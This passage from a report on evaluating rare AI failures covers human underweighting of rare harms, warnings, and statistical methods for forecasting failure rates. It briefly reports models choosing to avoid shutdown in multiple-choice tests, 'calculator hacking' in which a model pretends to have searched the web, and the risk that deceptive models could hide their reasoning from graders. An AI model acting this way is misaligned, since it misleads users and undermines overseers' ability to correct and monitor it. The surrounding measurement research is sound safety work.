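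Graders can also miss harms for reasons unrelated to rarity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models that check AI-written clinical notes are poor at detecting omissions, and none of five kinds of remedy made them reliable. Such a grader could miss an answer that is dangerous because it omits a warning, whether that happens once in ten answers or once in 10,000.

### How developers report that they found nothing

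Managers, regulators and the public mostly learn about a model's rare failures from documents its developer publishes, such as system cards, which describe the model and its safety tests at release. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the results of similar prompts were correlated. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly complain that red-teaming is often made public only as a terse summary with little detail about the method.

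When a document does give the number of trials, readers can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that Google had experts judge two Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a test of that size found no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% by the exact form of the rule of three. Developers can publish much more informative figures, as OpenAI did when it estimated failures per 100,000 ChatGPT answers.

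The benchmarks behind many of these documents have the same weakness. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues examined, 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of prompts that a model passes or fails, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity. A reader told that a model failed 1% of the prompts may therefore not know how precise that figure is or whether the failed responses were rude or dangerous.

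Kaur recommends that developers publish the number of trials, the number of failures and an upper bound for each kind of harm. A developer whose model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench would then report that the failure rate on such prompts is probably below 1 in 174, not just that it observed no harmful outputs. The latter statement alone gives readers neither a probability nor a sample, so they have less information than either group in the classic experiments.

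How people respond to these wordings is still an open question, but an inexpensive experiment could test it. Researchers could present the same clean result to managers in three ways ("no harmful outputs observed", "0 of 520" and "probably below 1 in 174") and ask whether they would release the model. If managers approved release most often after reading "no harmful outputs observed", developers' choice of words would be adding to the underweighting of rare harms. If they approved it equally often with all three wordings, better reporting alone would probably not make them more cautious.

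## Which remedies have changed how people weigh rare events?

Researchers have led people to give rare events more weight by listing the possible outcomes, highlighting the rare ones and issuing warnings. Raising the weight by the right amount is harder. Some of these remedies would probably have much the same effect on a 10% risk as on a 0.1% risk, so they could correct the weight people give the first but make them greatly overweight the second.

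Researchers have tested two of the remedies, warnings about errors and descriptions of known failures, with AI. These tests used simulated AI that failed far more often than current models produce dangerous answers. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of gambles, medicines and other risks.

Larger samples and higher payoffs reduce sampling error but do not fully close the gap. Most of the remedies below instead change what people know or notice about the sample they have.

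### Listing the outcomes that could have happened

People can't give weight to an outcome they don't know about. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, tested what happens when they find out. They had 111 students in Los Angeles draw ten times from each of two buttons and say which they would choose if real money were at stake. After the draws, the buttons showed some students only the outcomes they had drawn and showed the others every possible outcome, without probabilities. A student who had drawn ten zeros from a button might learn that it could also produce a loss of 32.

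The table combines the groups and shows how many students made the choice consistent with giving weight to the rare outcome. Each figure is based on 16 to 70 students.

| Choice | Rare outcome neither drawn nor listed | Not drawn, but listed | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for sure, to avoid a 10% chance of losing 32 | 6% | 54% | 70% |
| Take a 10% chance of winning 32 over a sure 3 | 5% | 63% | 70% |
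| Take a 2.5% chance of winning 32 over a 25% chance of winning 3 | 10% | 68% | 89% |

Participants who missed the rare outcome did so by chance, and the researchers chose who saw the full list. The large difference between the first two columns is therefore good evidence that seeing the list changed people's choices.

The sure loss in the first problem is a reasonable choice at the true probability of 10%, so the list may have corrected how about half the students weighed the large loss. But a button with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 32 could have produced the same ten zeros and the same list. That gamble loses only 0.032 on average, so a student who accepted a sure loss of 3 to avoid it would lose about 94 times as much.

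In Hadar and Fox's example, a driver who has never thought about a tyre blowout may not check the tyres before a long trip, but may go to great lengths to avoid one after a companion mentions it. A list of possible harms could affect testers in the same way. It would help most with harms they had not thought of, but it would not show how much to worry about each one. Adding an upper bound on each harm's rate, such as "below 3% after 100 clean answers", would help them judge that. The students in the experiment chose immediately after seeing their list, so the results do not show whether the effect lasts.

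Listing the possible outcomes can also change how people see the safe option. Hadar and Fox cite an experiment in which 28% of people chose a button that always paid 3 over one with an 80% chance of paying 4. When labels listed each button's possible outcomes, 60% chose the sure 3, presumably because a button labelled only "3" looked certain to pay 3. In their own second experiment, 73% of students chose the sure 3 when it came in their first problem, but only 29% did after a problem in which both buttons sometimes paid nothing. Some apparent neglect of rare events may therefore be doubt about whether the safe option is safe. If this applies to AI, a manager might be more willing to delay a release when someone spells out exactly what losses the delay would cause.

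### Highlighting rare outcomes and revealing values late

In *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience*, Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues report four experiments with 489 students in Sydney. Students watched a virtual robot draw balls from two boxes. Blue balls paid money and red balls paid nothing. One group saw what each blue ball was worth as the robot drew it, while the other learned the values only when it was time to choose. Every student's sample matched the true proportions, so sampling error could not explain any difference.

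The researchers estimated decision weights with a different formula from the one used earlier:

w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^γ]

As before, a γ below 1 means that people overweight small probabilities. The estimated γ was 1.02 for students who saw the values while sampling and 0.69 for those who learned them later. The first group therefore gave a 10% chance a weight of about 0.10, and the second group gave it a weight of about 0.17.

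In two of the experiments, the researchers also highlighted the riskier box's rare outcome for some students by playing a tone and flashing the ball for about 0.7 seconds whenever it came up. Among students who saw the values while sampling, highlighting a rare win lowered γ from 1.06 to 0.75, which raised the weight of a 10% chance from about 0.09 to 0.15. It made little difference to students who didn't yet know the values.

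Both methods made students overweight rare wins relative to their true probability, whereas students in the ordinary version of the task weighted them about right. If evaluators underweight a rare harm only because their samples miss it, either method could lead them to overweight it instead.

Highlighting changed choices only when the rare outcome was a prize. It had no effect when the rare outcome was the worse one, as a harmful AI output would be. The experiment therefore doesn't support a company's marking harmful answers in red to make reviewers take them seriously.

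However, the worse outcome was only a payment of $0, never a loss. Hotaling and colleagues suggest that this may be why highlighting failed. Suppose people keep a running value *v* for each box and adjust it after every draw:

v(new) = v(old) + δ × (outcome − v(old))

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly each draw counts. If highlighting multiplies the outcome by 1.5, a win of 16 has the effect of a win of 24, but an outcome of zero doesn't change. A loss of 32 would have the effect of a loss of 48, so highlighting real losses might work. Alternatively, winning nothing may not hold people's attention because they regard it as a non-event. Repeating the experiment with losses would show whether highlighting can make people more cautious.

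Even if highlighting harmful answers can change how people weigh them, those answers first have to appear in the sample, and small samples usually miss very rare ones. An automated judge would also have to recognise them as harmful.

The evidence for revealing values late is mixed too. Hadar and Fox also had some students draw symbols and learn their values only afterwards, which made no significant difference to their choices in any of the six problems. Hotaling and colleagues think that experiment had too few participants and too much sampling error to detect a modest effect. In their own data, the effect of late values came mainly from boxes with a small chance of a prize. When the riskier box usually paid and sometimes gave nothing, late values either made no clear difference or led to slightly fewer risky choices.

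A similar procedure for AI testing would have people count a type of output before they learn how much damage it can do. The experiments suggest that this could lead people to give a rare event more weight, but the experiments tested gains, and the evidence that it works for bad outcomes is weak.

### Stating the odds as well as letting people sample

Telling people the true odds beforehand may not stop them from underweighting rare events. Erev describes an experiment in which participants read the odds, then chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. In the first five rounds they got no feedback, and they chose the sure loss 51% of the time. From the sixth round, they saw the outcomes of both options. After five rounds of feedback, they took the risk 65% of the time.

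Both options lose 1 on average, so neither choice was worse, and 51% is close to an even split. The change is still informative. Five rounds have a 77% chance of containing no large loss, so most people had just seen the risky option turn out better five times in a row. Hertwig and Wulff report a similar result from an analysis of 14 well-known oddities in how people choose from descriptions. Most disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of feedback, even though people had a complete description of the options.

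A warning may have more influence if people read it before they have had good results. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested this with a much rarer event than most studies of the gap use. Participants made 100 choices between a button that always paid $0.10 and one that paid $0.13 but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. A warning stated this chance. One group read it before their first choice, and the other read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the beginning.

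The researchers compared the last 50 choices, when both groups had read the warning. In the first experiment, people who had read it early chose the risky button 44% of the time, 19 points less than those who had read it late, though the difference could be due to chance. In the second, where everyone saw what both buttons paid, the figures were 53% for the early warning and 80% for the late one. Both analyses left out the few people who saw the $15 loss. In the third experiment, the researchers could include everyone because any loss came only at the end. The figures were 46% for the early warning and 71% for the late one.

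Barron and colleagues found two reasons for the difference. People tend to repeat earlier choices, and those who got the late warning were already used to the risky button. People also seemed to give the warning more weight when it came first. The researchers estimate that the early warning's advantage was about 35 points just after the late warning and about 20 points by the last choice, at the end of a session that took at most half an hour.

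In a fourth experiment, participants watched outcomes for 50 rounds before they began to choose. The timing of the warning no longer made a significant difference, and even people who had read it at the start chose the risky button 77% of the time. An evaluator who hears that a model fails once in 1,000 answers, reads 50 harmless ones and then advises on its release is in a similar position. A user who decides after each answer whether to check the next one is more like the participants in the first three experiments. The results suggest that an early warning would help users more than evaluators, although no participants in these experiments judged an AI.

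It is debatable whether the early warning corrected people's choices. The risky button paid $0.115 per choice on average and the safe one $0.10. If *w* is the weight of the $15 loss, the two are equally good when

0.13 × (1 − w) − 15w = 0.10, so w ≈ 0.002

Someone who prefers the safe button therefore either acts as if the loss is at least twice as likely as it is or dislikes risking a $15 loss. By expected value, people who kept taking the risk after a late warning chose better, and the early warning made many people too cautious.

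Barron and colleagues disagree, arguing that the early warning brought people closer to what they would want if they had all the information. They gave 50 other people a full description of both buttons and asked them to commit to 100 plays. Only 28% chose the risky button, and in a version where people could divide the plays between the buttons, 24% of plays went to it. But if people overweight rare losses when they read about them, their choices from a description aren't a neutral standard either. Who bears the loss also matters for AI, because a participant can reasonably accept a small risk to their own earnings, but an evaluator accepts risks on behalf of the public.

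### How long warnings last outside the laboratory

Evidence from consumer products also suggests that warnings work less well on people who have already used the product safely. Barron and colleagues cite a study of the stomach drug cisapride, which received the strongest type of US safety warning in 1995. Use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Repeat users may have trusted their safe experience, but they may also have needed the drug more or already known that they tolerated it.

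People who are more familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, calls this the familiarity effect and describes it as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. How familiar a product feels is only weakly related to how much people have used it, so they might also disregard a chatbot's warnings because it feels familiar, even if they have rarely used it.

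The effect of a warning can reverse over time. The consumer group Public Citizen describes a study of advertisements, some of which mentioned risky side effects. People who saw these warnings bought less at first. But they bought more than people who had seen only the benefits when the product would arrive three months later, or when two weeks had passed since they saw the advertisement. The warning may have made the seller seem honest, and this impression may have outlasted the worry about side effects. A company that lists its model's dangers could gain trust in the same way, so researchers should measure a warning's effect both on the day people see it and weeks later.

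Hertwig and Wulff suggest that warnings might work better if they acknowledged people's safe experience and explained why it is misleading. For example, a warning could tell users that most people will never see a dangerous answer in 100 conversations, even if the model gives thousands of them a day. They add that a message can backfire if it mentions how many people ignore a risk, because readers may conclude that ignoring it is normal. The suggestions are reasonable, but *Subjective integration of probabilistic information from experience and description* notes that very little is known about how well people combine their own experience with descriptions of a risk.

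### Warning people that an AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 participants. Participants acted as doctors and classified images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all of the same type. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

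In the first experiment, some people read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The later experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of image on which the AI was always wrong.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
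|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, AI never on | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments show that a sentence or two can make people follow bad advice less often. They don't establish that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy rate, because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" never differed significantly.

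In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and people who had the AI's advice made around eight times as many errors on these images as people who worked alone. After the AI was switched off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the group that had never used it, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from picking up the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups still did not differ significantly from each other, so this evidence is weak.

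The warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, participants classified the other images about equally well whatever message they had read. This may have been because the task was easy enough for them to check the AI's advice themselves. A user who asks about an unfamiliar medicine can't check the answers this way, and a warning might lead them either to ignore good answers or to carry on as before.

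The results also show that people can know roughly how often an AI fails and still not act on it, as participants in some of the laboratory gambles did. The AI's true error rate was 16.7%. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about its accuracy gave the closest estimate of the three groups, 22.3%, yet they followed the most bad advice. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27.3% and followed the least.

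An error rate of 16.7% just meets the psychologists' definition of rare, but it is more than 400 times GPT-5.1's rate of hateful answers. A numerical warning could have the opposite effect when the failure is very rare, because "0.04% of answers are hateful" may sound reassuring, while "20% of recommendations are wrong" sounds alarming. The second and third experiments took about 14 and 13 minutes on average, so they show only that the effects lasted a few minutes.

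### Describing an AI's known failures

A more specific warning describes where an AI tends to fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings before today's AI agents existed. They recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some got advice from a simulated AI, and some got the same advice plus descriptions of the AI's weak spots, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

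Each person judged 30 items. The AI was wrong on 7 of the 10 items that came with a description, but on only 1 of the other 20. In two of the three tasks, the reviews and the birds, people who had both the AI's advice and the descriptions did significantly better than people who worked alone. But they didn't do significantly better overall than people who had only the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much the descriptions added.

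The descriptions clearly helped people catch the AI's mistakes in only one group of items, two similar kinds of woodpecker. For the reviews, people learned that the AI was probably wrong but had no good way to find the right answer. Cabrera and colleagues therefore recommend descriptions that also suggest what to do instead.

They also concluded that describing some failures led people to rely more on the AI for other items. That was useful in the experiment, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. It could be dangerous if nobody has described the worst failures. A user who sees a warning beside medical questions might assume that answers about household chemicals are safe because they have no warning. The evidence for this extra reliance is weak, because accuracy on the other items was not significantly higher with descriptions than with the AI's advice alone.

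The experiment did not measure decision weights, so it can't show whether people gave the failures too much weight. The described failures were also common within their groups, at 60% and 80%. Users told about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 medical answers would have much less reason to override any particular answer, though they might still decide to check the important ones.

### Simulated experience

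Researchers can also turn a description into an experience. Hertwig and Wulff describe a tool that Kaufmann and colleagues built for investors. Students at a German university divided $100 between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read the expected return, while others drew possible returns one at a time as the screen built up a picture of the whole range. Those who drew returns estimated both the expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately. They also put more money into the risky fund.

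Simulation can also correct beliefs about very rare events. In another study that Hertwig and Wulff describe, people in South Africa played a dice game that represented their chance of winning the national lottery, which was about the same as rolling nine sixes at once:

(1/6)⁹ ≈ 1 in 10 million

The game appeared to correct their mistaken beliefs about the odds. A game like this can easily show that a prize is unlikely, because players keep failing to win it. But the aim with a dangerous output is usually to stop people from treating a small risk as zero, and a realistic simulation could make that error worse. If a model fails once in 1,000 answers, 95% of people who draw 50 simulated answers will see no failure.

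A designer could include a harmful answer in every set of 50, but people would then see failures at 20 times their true rate of 1 in 1,000 and might overweight them. Simulating whole days of use instead of single answers might work better. If the model gives a million answers a day, each simulated day would contain about 1,000 harmful ones, and nobody would miss them. The screen would also have to show the total number of answers, because 1,000 harmful ones could seem alarming without it. This is a proposal, and its effect on how people judge a model is unknown.

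The effects of simulated experience may also fade, since even those of real experience do. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study in which young drivers who had been in a severe collision made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months afterwards. These behaviours increased again in the third month, although they stayed below their level before the collision. A brief simulation therefore probably needs repeating.

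### Pooling observations and enforcing rules

The remaining remedies rely less on individual judgment. When testers pool their results, as in the earlier example of 50 people who each read 20 answers, most of them learn about failures they did not see. Pooling corrects the sample rather than the weight people give to rare failures. Decision-makers would then read a count such as "10 of 1,000". In Klingebiel and Zhu's experiment, people who read such counts had estimated weights closer to the true probabilities than people who drew the samples. A pooled count also keeps one tester's early, alarming discovery from dominating the decision. The closest test of pooling, by Epping and colleagues, combined judgments of cell images, not AI outputs.

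A stronger remedy is to set the rule for release before testing. For example, a company could decide not to release a model until the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them. The decision would then depend less on whether the testers felt reassured after the first few hundred.

Whoever chooses the threshold may still misjudge a tiny probability. But they can choose it before a long run of harmless answers makes the danger seem remote. The experiments on early warnings suggest that a stated risk influences people most before such a run.

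People may also break the rule because skipping a safety check usually has no bad consequences. Hertwig and Wulff give this as one reason workplace accidents continue despite warnings, regulations and protective equipment, especially when ignoring the precautions speeds up the work. A penalty can help, but if it is rare, people may underweight it just as they underweight a rare accident.

Erev uses a choice from Kahneman and Tversky to compare two fines, a certain fine of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fine of 5,000. When people are told the odds, their choices suggest that the rare, severe fine would be the better deterrent, but the effect of experience suggests the opposite. Someone who skips 100 checks has a 90% chance of never paying the severe fine and will probably learn that skipping is safe, while someone who pays the small fine every time learns at once that it isn't. A company could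 apply the same principle without fines by having its release software block a model until the required tests are complete, so that skipping any test immediately delays the release.

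## Can statistical methods measure behaviours too rare to sample?

Statistical methods can estimate the rates of some failures that ordinary testing would miss, but each relies on assumptions that testers can only partly check. A company that won't release a model until a harm is rarer than some threshold needs such an estimate. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30 million answers without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 10 million. The methods below need far fewer answers, and they give a manager an estimated rate instead of a tester's impression.

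### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, gives each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being studied. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.001.

A test that collects one answer per prompt can't distinguish a prompt that rarely produces a harmful answer from one that does so once in a billion attempts, because both will almost always produce a refusal. The difference matters after release, when much of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to produce harmful answers. As people send more prompts, the highest probability of harm among them is likely to rise. Researchers measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise within a small test and extend the trend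 to a larger number of prompts.

They first convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score, which rises as *p* rises:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then rank the prompts. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks the most dangerous 1/1,000 of prompts, the second highest marks the most dangerous 2/1,000, and so on. If *S(ψ)* is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line:

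ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. The worst of *n* prompts should be about as dangerous as the top 1/*n* of all prompts, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. The researchers assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail becomes a straight line on this scale. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so it is reasonable but unproven. If the real tail has another shape, the forecast could get worse as *n* grows.

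### A worked forecast

Suppose testers measure 1,000 prompts and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ for the top 1% of prompts and 10⁻³ for the top 0.1%. The formulas then give *a* ≈ −4.51 and *b* ≈ −15.62. A shortcut is to multiply the exponent by the same factor for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Here the exponent goes from −5 to −3, so the factor is 0.6.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
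|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 1 in 63 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 | 1 in 12 |

Testing these 1,000 prompts once each would probably produce no harmful answers. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 similar prompts would produce a harmful answer about once in 12 attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts at the top. If the line had given 1 in 2,000 for the top 0.1% instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 27. Fitting the line to ten prompts reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

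### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. For each topic, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. Using four Anthropic models, the researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against larger sets. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

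The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What the researchers forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen danger level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

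For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average error in absolute terms was below 0.02. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

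The third row of the table combines the risk from all prompts. If each of *n* prompts receives one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63%. The overall risk can therefore be high even when the risk from each prompt is low.

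Most of these results concern the probability that the model writes one particular sentence, which researchers can compute without sampling any answers, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers per prompt and counted any that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The key-term check was crude, since an answer can contain the term without being useful to anyone.

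The method also worked fairly well for a different kind of failure. The researchers had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. They then measured how often each prompt led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the small test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act.

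The forecasts depend on test prompts and post-release prompts coming from the same source. This condition fails when people change their approach after each refusal. The test must also be large enough to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. The researchers checked forecasts only for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. A popular model may receive billions of prompts a day, and extending the line from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean forecasting for a set a million times larger than the test.

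### Sampling failures more often and correcting for it

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier set out the general problem of estimating a probability too small to measure by random sampling. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe. In their version, a tester knows the model *M* and the distribution of inputs *D*, and wants the probability that the model's output is a particular word fragment *t*:

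P(M(x) = t), where x is a random input from D

Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling looks for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects the estimate for that selection. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal scores for each possible output and estimates the probability from its tail. They found that importance sampling was more accurate and that both approaches beat ordinary sampling. However, their models were very small, with one to four layers, and the rare output was a single word fragment, which is much easier to recognise than a harmful answer.

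Importance sampling uses the formula

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ) / Q(zᵢ)

where *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *P* is the ordinary probability of each case, and *Q* is its probability in the altered sample. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of input, which makes up 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs. A tester makes it half of the sample instead, so each failure counts for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 100 of 1,000 answers are failures, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would probably have contained no failures at all.

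Other kinds of input may also cause failures. If the altered sample almost never includes them, the estimate will usually be too low, and researchers won't be able to tell from the results.

Angell and colleagues applied this idea to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They altered a model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. Each estimate covers a single prompt, so testers still have to choose which prompts to study and estimate how often users send them. The altered version must also produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, and the judge must recognise them.

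Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling on inputs in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million answers to measure that failure rate with a standard error one-tenth its size. The researchers used school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could vary, giving about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered on a few versions. On one problem, 81% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came when a particular number was 35.

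Kim and colleagues used an algorithm that learned where the failures were and drew more samples there. On one problem, it needed 156 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling for an equally precise estimate. The reduction was usually much smaller, and on another problem there was none. It also depended on how they defined a failure. The model answered each question several times, and they counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong. The 156-fold reduction came with 16 answers per vote, and it almost disappeared with four. Users normally receive one answer, so the large reduction does not apply to the failures they would see.

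The method depends on failures clustering, and they may cluster less when a model's errors are partly random, as they are in single answers. The experiment also had an answer key, a known list of inputs, and equal probabilities for all versions of a problem. A tester who wants to estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice has none of these.

### Working up to a severe failure in steps

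Another approach breaks one very rare event into several less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. The method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

To test Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers gave it 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens (word fragments) long. They then varied those prompts, discarded any variation whose answer fell below that length, and again kept the top tenth. The threshold rose to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% of answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was

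0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This is about 1 in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 answers, and an ordinary sample of that size would have contained only about one answer that long.

The approach needs a scale that runs from less severe cases up to the failure itself. Answer length is such a scale, but many harms don't have one. Whether an AI agent tries to break into a website, for example, may be a yes-or-no matter with no near misses to extrapolate from.

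The larger problem is that the estimates can depend heavily on where the prompts come from. The researchers generated random numbers and turned them into strings of 40 word fragments using the vocabulary of a second model. The resulting distribution of prompts is precisely defined but doesn't resemble what users write. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's.

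Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their estimates as rates in real use. The estimates are better suited to comparing models on the same set of prompts. They agreed well with ordinary sampling in the four cases the team checked, but nobody has verified the estimates for the rarest behaviours.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses real user conversations to forecast how often a new model will fail. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last answer from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted failures in the new answers, and the team used the failure rate as the forecast. After release, the team checked the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

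The study covered 20 kinds of failure and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. OpenAI reports that the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 in the median case. Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in 7.

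The usual test can be misleading about extremist content. It found no extremist answers from either GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, but the rate in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted a much smaller increase. At rates this low, the figures probably depend on a few answers.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that each failure would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation did better than this assumption on 11 of the 20 failures, but not on average. It was more useful when the rate changed substantially, doing better on 8 of the 11 failures where this happened. The team improved its method after the model's release but finalised these forecasts before looking at the results.

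The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, down from the previous model's 11.0. The real rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that a perfectly realistic simulation would have kept every error within a factor of about 2.5.

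The method also assumes that new users will behave like earlier ones. That may fail when a product gains new abilities and people start using it in new ways. The study left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them. Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations. When the team used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still low enough to give outsiders a rough idea of the risk.

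Checking forecasts against real use does not reveal harms that the grader overlooks. The same grader scores both, so these harms will be missing from the forecast and the result, and the forecast will look accurate. For deceptive behaviour, the graders also rely on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so they could miss deception if a model stopped writing its reasoning down or learned to disguise it.

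Replaying conversations is still ordinary sampling, so it can't measure the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Failures that nobody has thought of must be more common than that, because an automated audit has to notice them first. The team assumed that the audit would catch any new failure that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 answers. A failure that occurs in 1 in 35,000 answers would appear about 20 times on average and would have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. The team's only evidence that the audit works this well is that it would have found calculator hacking in an earlier model.

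### Finding typical examples of a rare failure

An estimated rate does not tell a manager what the failure looks like. Red-teamers can supply examples, but a failure that someone worked hard to produce may not resemble the ones users will meet. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested methods for finding typical examples. If *S* is the set of answers that show the behaviour, the methods try to draw answers from

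P(y | S) = P(y) / P(S), for answers y in S

A good method therefore produces each kind of failure as often as it occurs among the model's real failures.

The researchers generated a billion short answers, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, from a model with only 0.8 billion parameters to see what the real failures looked like. Their 21 tasks involved simple behaviours that a program could recognise exactly, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. These behaviours had probabilities ranging from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. The researchers scored each method by how well it covered the real failures and how realistic its own examples were.

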